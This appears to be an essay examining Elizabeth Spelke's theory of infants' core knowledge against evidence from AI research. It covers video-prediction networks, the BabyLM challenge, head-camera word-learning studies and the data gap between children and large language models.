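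Still, V-JEPA's success shows that knowledge of objects can be learned from video. That makes it hard to argue that this knowledge must be innate because no general learner could get it from experience. Spelke's better argument, which never depended on that claim, is supported by her 2024 experiment with newly hatched chicks. Half of the chicks had never seen anything go behind a screen, and they still looked for the hidden object in the right place. This suggests that at least one animal doesn't learn about objects the way V-JEPA did, by seeing many of them disappear and come back.

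Understanding of cause is harder to test, because a network can predict a collision without representing one object as making the other move. A 2020 benchmark called CLEVRER, which Tenenbaum helped to create, addresses this with questions about 20,000 videos of colliding objects. Some questions only require a description, while others ask what would have happened if one of the objects hadn't been there. Its creators built a program that combined neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, and it answered 42% of these counterfactual questions correctly. A DeepMind network without the symbolic machinery reached about 76% soon afterwards, although it too received the scene already divided into object-like parts. Both systems were trained on videos containing only cubes, spheres and cylinders. Babies' sense that a hand causes an effect by touching something applies much more widely.

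### Models that combine language and images

Researchers can use language models that accept pictures to test core knowledge without relying on text alone. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2025), Yijiang Li and colleagues wrote questions about images and videos and put them to more than 200 models. The questions covered twelve abilities, from object permanence, which appears in infancy, to tool use and understanding other people's intentions.

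Children master these abilities roughly in order. The models tended to do better on the later abilities than on the early ones, and larger models improved much less on the early ones. To test whether correct answers reflected understanding, the team changed only the detail in a picture that determined the right answer, so that a different answer became correct. Many models still gave the usual answer. Larger models were no less likely to do this, which suggests that they had learned what such pictures normally show.

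This is the closest anyone has come to testing the idea that LLMs lack what babies have, and the result supports it for the models of that time. But answering a question in words about a picture demands much more than watching a stage, so a model could fail because it misread the image or the question. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and a weakness that persisted across sizes in one generation may not persist in the next, particularly if developers train on more video.

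### Geometry

Spelke thinks that human mathematics grows out of infant knowledge. She points out that adults who lose their core sense of number through injury can no longer calculate, and that mathematicians working on difficult problems activate the same brain systems as children doing simple tasks with numbers or shapes. Her claim is about people, so the major theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 don't necessarily refute it.

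But she also separates core geometry and number from formal mathematics. She thinks core knowledge "lacks the power" of explicit concepts because it has no exact numbers above the smallest ones and can't represent three people as both individuals and a group of three. She suggests that language, with its hierarchical structure, lets children build the mature concepts. A system trained on mathematical writing starts with the definitions, notation and thousands of years of proofs that people invented, if she is right, by relying on core knowledge.

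Inheritance from text can't be the whole explanation, though. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems after training on about 100 million artificial examples, with no human proofs among them. A program generated the examples by applying rules of deduction to random diagrams. People wrote the rules, so the system still inherited the basic concepts of geometry, but it didn't need to imitate how people reason with those concepts. A machine can evidently do formal geometry without first finding its way around a room. This counts against the idea that any mathematician must have core knowledge, but Spelke has never asserted that. It also leaves open how human children learn geometry.

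Machines have been far less impressive at spatial intuition than at proofs. In 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked four leading models that accept images questions such as whether two circles overlapped and how many times two lines crossed. On average, the models answered a little under 60% correctly. A system at the time could discuss Euclid and still miscount the crossings in a simple drawing, though newer models probably do better.

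Another experiment shows how hard it is to decide which human ability a machine should match. Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed people and baboons six shapes and had them pick the odd one out. People from different cultures, including young children, found this much easier when the shapes were regular, like squares, than when they were irregular. The baboons didn't, and image-recognition networks behaved like the baboons. In 2024 Declan Campbell and colleagues reported that larger pretrained networks behaved more like people. Neither result reveals much about core geometry as Spelke defines it, because she thinks we share it with other animals, and the baboons didn't find regular shapes easier as people did. The larger networks may have acquired something closer to the geometry that she attributes to language and culture.

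### Grounding

Many critics of LLMs argue that the models lack grounding, meaning that they learn how people use the word "ball" without any connection to balls. In a well-known 2020 version of this argument, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller held that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning links words to something outside language. Spelke has not made this argument about LLMs in any of the statements described here, though people easily attribute it to her because her theory gives an important role to knowledge that comes before words.

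Spelke's account of children does imply something like this claim. In her theory, infants already represent objects, places and people when they start learning words, so they have something to attach the words to. An LLM trained only on text starts without these representations, but that doesn't mean text can't supply them later. In 2024 she broadened her definition of learning from "perceptual" encounters with a thing to any "informational" encounter, partly to include what people learn from text and testimony. A child who has never seen a volcano can learn about volcanoes from a book, but uses other concepts to understand it. The disagreement is about whether a system could get those concepts from text too.

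Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested a small part of this in 2022. They showed GPT-3 a few grids made of text characters, each labelled with a direction such as "left", and asked it to name the directions in new grids. They did the same with colour words and numerical colour codes. The largest version of GPT-3 could often name directions and colours missing from the examples, and could still do so when the researchers rotated the whole system of directions. It did much worse when they assigned the words at random. The model had apparently learned from text how directions and colours relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to connect those relations to the grids and codes. Processing a numerical code is very different from seeing a colour, but the result is difficult to explain if text contains nothing about the world except the order of words.

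## Whether the data gap shows that children need innate knowledge

GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Children learn to talk from much less language. Researchers call this difference the data gap, and it suggests a simple argument for innate knowledge. If a machine that starts with no knowledge needs that much text to learn a language, then a child who needs only a few years of talk must start with some knowledge.

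### The size of the gap

The Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank told MIT Technology Review in August 2026 that toddlers start speaking in sentences after hearing an estimated 10 to 30 million words (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). If you train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 30 million words, Frank said, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid".

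Meta trained Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. Researchers who want to train models on a human scale often allow 100 million words, which is close to what a child hears by the age of 13, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. Llama's training text was larger by a factor of

15,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 150,000

Compared with a toddler's 10 to 30 million words, the factor is between 500,000 and 1.5 million.

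An English token is about three quarters of a word on average, so counting words instead of tokens only lowers the ratio from 150,000 to roughly 110,000. A bigger problem is that Llama also learned chemistry, law, programming and many languages from its training text. Meta used 15 trillion tokens, roughly the most it could, because more text made the model more useful. The ratio compares this amount with roughly the least a child needs, even though Llama could have learned to form sentences from much less text.

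Children also see, touch and move. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that sight alone more than makes up the difference in data. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so a four-year-old who has spent 16,000 hours awake would have received about 115 million megabytes (16,000 × 3,600 × 2). Llama's training text, at four bytes per token, comes to about 60 million megabytes. But most of what we see in one second is the same as what we saw the second before. And Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in the 1980s that blind children learn to talk much as sighted children do, and even use words like "look" sensibly, so the quantity of visual data can't be what lets children learn a language from so few words.

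Some people count evolution as an earlier round of training. This largely restates Spelke's account, since she also credits evolution with core knowledge. But the size of the genome limits how much a child could inherit. The human genome has about three billion letters with four possible values each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 800 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much. A child can't inherit a trained network connection by connection, but could inherit compact instructions for building one that starts with a few useful expectations.

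The data gap shows that children learn language far more efficiently than today's LLMs do. It shows that children need innate knowledge only if nothing else could make a learner so efficient, and several researchers attribute their efficiency to other causes.

### Explanations that rely on experience

Linda Smith, a developmental psychologist at Indiana University, thinks that infants' experience is much better for learning than it looks. She and her colleagues put head cameras on babies and recorded 143 hours of what they saw. Faces were common in the early months and gave way to hands as the babies grew. Her group also found that a few objects, such as spoons and chairs, appear at mealtimes far more often than any others, and that children learn the names of these objects early. Later, toddlers hold toys so close that a single toy fills their view, and parents often name the toy at that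 moment. Smith thinks that children's physical development changes what they experience in an order that helps them learn, so less of their knowledge has to be innate.

Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics gives more weight to what children do. She and her colleagues set out a framework for explaining language acquisition in *Constructing language* (2025). Rowland says in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* that AI systems process data, "but children really live it". Children crawl towards new toys, put them in their mouths and point at whatever interests them, so they keep creating chances to learn. A language model gets the next piece of text whether or not that text would be useful at that moment.

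Spelke could accept most of this. She describes looking itself as exploration, guided by what infants already know. She also discusses experiments by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson in which infants explored objects that had seemed to do something impossible. Babies who had seen a ball seem to pass through a wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen it seem to float tended to drop it. If infants use core knowledge to recognize which events are strange, that knowledge may be part of what makes their exploring so productive, and active learning would then explain some of the gap without replacing innate knowledge.

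In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (2024), Rhodri Cusack of Trinity College Dublin and his colleagues suggest that babies use their helpless first months to learn general-purpose representations from what they see and hear. They argue against the view that human babies are helpless because their brains are unusually immature at birth. A foundation model is a large network that developers first train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. On the team's account, a two-year-old who picks up a word from a couple of examples would resemble a pretrained model that needs only a few examples of a new task.

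Spelke's chicks can't rule out pretraining in human infants, because chicks walk within hours of hatching and have no helpless period in which to pretrain. The newborns who matched syllables to objects are a bigger problem for the idea, because they had had very little time to pretrain on anything outside the womb.

In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object on more basic grounds that Spelke treats core knowledge simply as the innate product of evolution, and so fails to explain how the systems develop. Hormones, sounds and the brain's own activity all affect a fetus, so even an ability that works at birth has a developmental history. If an animal raised without some experience still develops an ability, that shows, in their view, only that the ability probably didn't require that experience. They want researchers to treat all stimulation as potentially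 crucial until evidence rules it out.

Spelke replies that nobody could meet this standard. Animals need beating hearts to live, so no experiment can remove every source of stimulation. The standard also makes learning the default explanation until someone disproves it, and she thinks this hurts empiricists most, because there is no point in running experiments on infant learning if everyone already accepts the answer. She also rejects their definition of learning as any functional change that results from experience. A fall can change how a person thinks, but "concussions are not learned". Spelke counts a system as learned only if it is shaped by information about the things it represents.

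Spelke seems right about the burden of proof, and researchers can at least test for learning in her narrower sense. But Moore and Lewkowicz are right that calling a system "innate" in her sense specifies when it works, not how it came to work. Even if the data gap proved that children have a head start, researchers would still have to explain where that head start came from.

### Grammar from a child's share of text

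The most direct test of whether a learner needs more than a child's data is to train one on a child's data. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in a competition called the BabyLM Challenge. Entrants train models on fewer than 100 million words in the "Strict" track and fewer than 10 million in "Strict-Small", as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains. Part of the text is speech to children, transcribed conversation and children's books. Models may go through the full text up to ten times, and entrants may use any amount of computing power.

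One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the first round beat Llama 2, a model trained on far more text, on the organisers' evaluation. The organisers nonetheless wrote that humans are "still the state of the art in language learning".

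GPT-BERT, which combines predicting the next word with filling in blanks, won both text tracks in 2024. After training on 100 million words, it chose the grammatical sentence in about 86% of BLiMP's pairs. On EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, it scored only about 58%, and guessing would score 50%. EWoK is a noisier test, but the difference is large, and world knowledge is much closer than grammar to what Spelke studies.

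*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2025 round, in which the organisers ranked models' performance on language tasks separately from their resemblance to human readers and speakers. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word category was trained to fill in hidden words, with the choice of which words to hide changing as training went on.

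The organisers had also set up tracks for models that learned from images as well as text, and for small models that learned by interacting with a larger one. These might have shown whether sight and conversation help as much as Rowland's account suggests. The call for the 2026 round, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), reports that no interactive entry beat the models in the Strict track and no entry that used images beat the organisers' own baselines. But exchanging text with a larger model is very different from having a parent, so these results count only against simple versions of the idea that sight and conversation help.

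In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 BabyLM competition had learned more than agreement between nouns and verbs. They had also learned many kinds of construction, meaning patterns that pair a form with a meaning. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared training on speech to children with training on Wikipedia in English, French and German. The speech to children had no consistent advantage, so its wording alone probably doesn't explain why children learn grammar from so little language. Transcripts leave out tone of voice and everything the speakers were doing.

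BabyLM mainly tests grammar, and its results challenge the view, associated with Noam Chomsky, that children hear too little to learn grammar without innate rules. They are less of a challenge to Spelke, who writes that she "took no stand on how infants learn their language", though she does say that research on homesigners fits Carey's suggestion of a seventh core system, one for acquiring language. The BabyLM results suggest that a learner can acquire quite a lot of grammar without such a system. But choosing the better of two sentences, as the tests require, is much easier than holding a conversation, and Frank's "nonsense generator" may well pass many of the same tests.

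### Sounds, words and meanings

BabyLM models also have an advantage over babies, because their text is already divided into words. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, a Princeton preprint, started from sound recordings instead. They installed cameras and microphones in fifteen American homes and recorded 12 to 14 hours a day for up to the first thousand days of a child's life. For eight of the children, the recordings contained between 6 and 27 million words each.

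The team trained a separate network on each child's recordings, in the order the child heard them. One part of the network learned to divide speech into units of 20 milliseconds, and another learned to predict the next unit. The network had no information about English at first. After training on two years' worth of recordings from a child the team calls Coral, it had units that corresponded to 38 of 39 English speech sounds. Its vocabulary also grew at about the rate Coral's parents reported. Across the eight children, each child and the matching network reached the same share of the vocabulary at ages that differed by 22 days on average.

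This is impressive, but the network's "words" are sequences of sounds. The researchers counted a word as learned once the network had confidently predicted its sounds 15 times, while Coral's parents reported which words she understood. The network had no access to anything the words referred to, so the study tests the learning of sounds and word forms, not meaning, grammar or knowledge of the world. The researchers also replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech made from transcripts, and adjusted the learning rate and two other settings for each child, which makes the close match less surprising.

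Raviv and colleagues' most useful result for the data gap may be that Coral's network needed repetition to learn words. It heard about 10 million tokens a year, but learned almost no words if it heard them only a few times. It had to go over past speech at the end of every day, for a total of about 25 to 30 exposures. The researchers compare this to the way sleeping brains replay the day's events. If children do something similar, counting the words they hear greatly underestimates how much practice they get from each sentence.

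In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University tested whether a model could learn what words mean. They used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that a boy named Sam wore at times between the ages of six months and about two years. Their model had one network for images and one for transcribed speech. Training moved the representations of a video frame and the words spoken at that moment closer together, and moved those of mismatched frames and words apart. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* quotes Vong as saying that nothing in the networks gave the model clues about how language works.

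Given a word such as "ball" and four images, the model picked the right image 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Lake told Scientific American that current models can generalise from less input than they get. The psycholinguist Evan Kidd, who wasn't involved, said in Science News' *How do babies learn words?* that infants may not need many specialised mechanisms to start learning words. But the four images came from Sam's own videos and covered only 22 kinds of thing. On clean pictures of objects, the model was right only about 35% of the time.

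Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), a group of Meta researchers and academic partners including Frank, set a harder test in *EgoBabyVLM*, using 863 hours of head-camera video from the BabyView collection. They first measured how closely the speech matched the picture, and found that parents mostly talk about things that are not in front of the camera. An existing model scored how well each utterance matched the frame at that moment and how well it matched a random frame. On a scale from 0 (real and random pairs are indistinguishable) to 1 (they are completely distinct), captioned photographs scored 0.916 and the babies' video scored 0.012.

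The researchers then trained two kinds of model on this video and tested how well they matched nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions to pictures. The models scored 53.6% and 50.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The same designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% when trained on captioned photographs. Even when the researchers gave three quarters of the photographs the wrong captions, the better design scored 61.2%, so the babies' video is harder to learn from than mostly mislabelled photographs.

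A network trained only on the transcripts of the babies' video scored 73% on separate tests of grammar, and adding the images did not improve its score. The missing step seems to be connecting words to the world. Lin and colleagues suggest that future models should follow gaze and pointing, keep track of things for longer, and connect words to actions. Smith and Rowland would recommend much the same, and Spelke might too, given her findings on newborns and direct gaze. The models' failure gives little help in choosing between the theories, because they all predict that a network with none of these abilities will do poorly.

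### Physical and social knowledge

Spelke's thesis is mainly about what infants know of the world before they have words, and the experiment that comes closest to testing it used no language. In the Stanford study *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of BabyView video, the equivalent of about three months of waking life. The network receives one frame and a tenth of the patches of another frame from less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the network has to use the few patches from the second to infer what has moved.

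After training, the researchers find out what the network has learned by making small changes to its input. To find an object, they move one patch of the picture and see what else the network moves with it. If the patch is on a cup, the network moves the rest of the cup but not the table. On SpelkeBench, a test of dividing scenes into objects named after Spelke, this method worked about as well as some systems that had learned from pictures labelled by people. In short clips of a hand moving one or two objects, the network made nearly perfect predictions in most categories, including whether an object holds together and whether pushing one thing moves another.

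The team also trained the network on 132 hours of video from a single child, less than two weeks of waking life, and most results hardly changed. Showing it the clips in the order the child had lived them also made little difference. This is weak evidence against Smith's idea that experience comes in a helpful order, though this child was already nine months old when the recordings began. A version of V-JEPA 2, a successor to the Meta network that Garrido and colleagues tested, did worse on the physical tests when it trained on the same babies' video, so the right design can evidently substitute for a great deal of data.

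Aw and colleagues conclude that their result challenges strong nativist accounts, in which infants have extensive innate concepts. They still call their own position a form of nativism, because they assume that the network's architecture, its learning rule and the procedures for querying it are innate. One of those procedures finds objects by moving a patch and seeing what moves with it. This works only because its designer already knew that the parts of an object move together, and Spelke attributes the same expectation to newborns. So the experiment shows that most knowledge of particular objects can come from experience, but part of the idea of an object may be built into the procedures instead of learned by the network.

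The study also leaves out some of the abilities that matter most to Spelke. It doesn't test whether the network expects a hidden object to continue to exist, because the network sees only two frames at a time. The children who recorded the videos were at least five months old and chose where to point the cameras, so if core knowledge guides what infants look at, it helped select the data.

These studies barely test social knowledge. Some components of the Stanford network track a hand when the network predicts what will happen to the object the hand is moving. Tracking a hand falls far short of expecting the person to want one object rather than another, as 11-month-olds do on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. None of these studies tested whether a model could learn that expectation from a baby's video.
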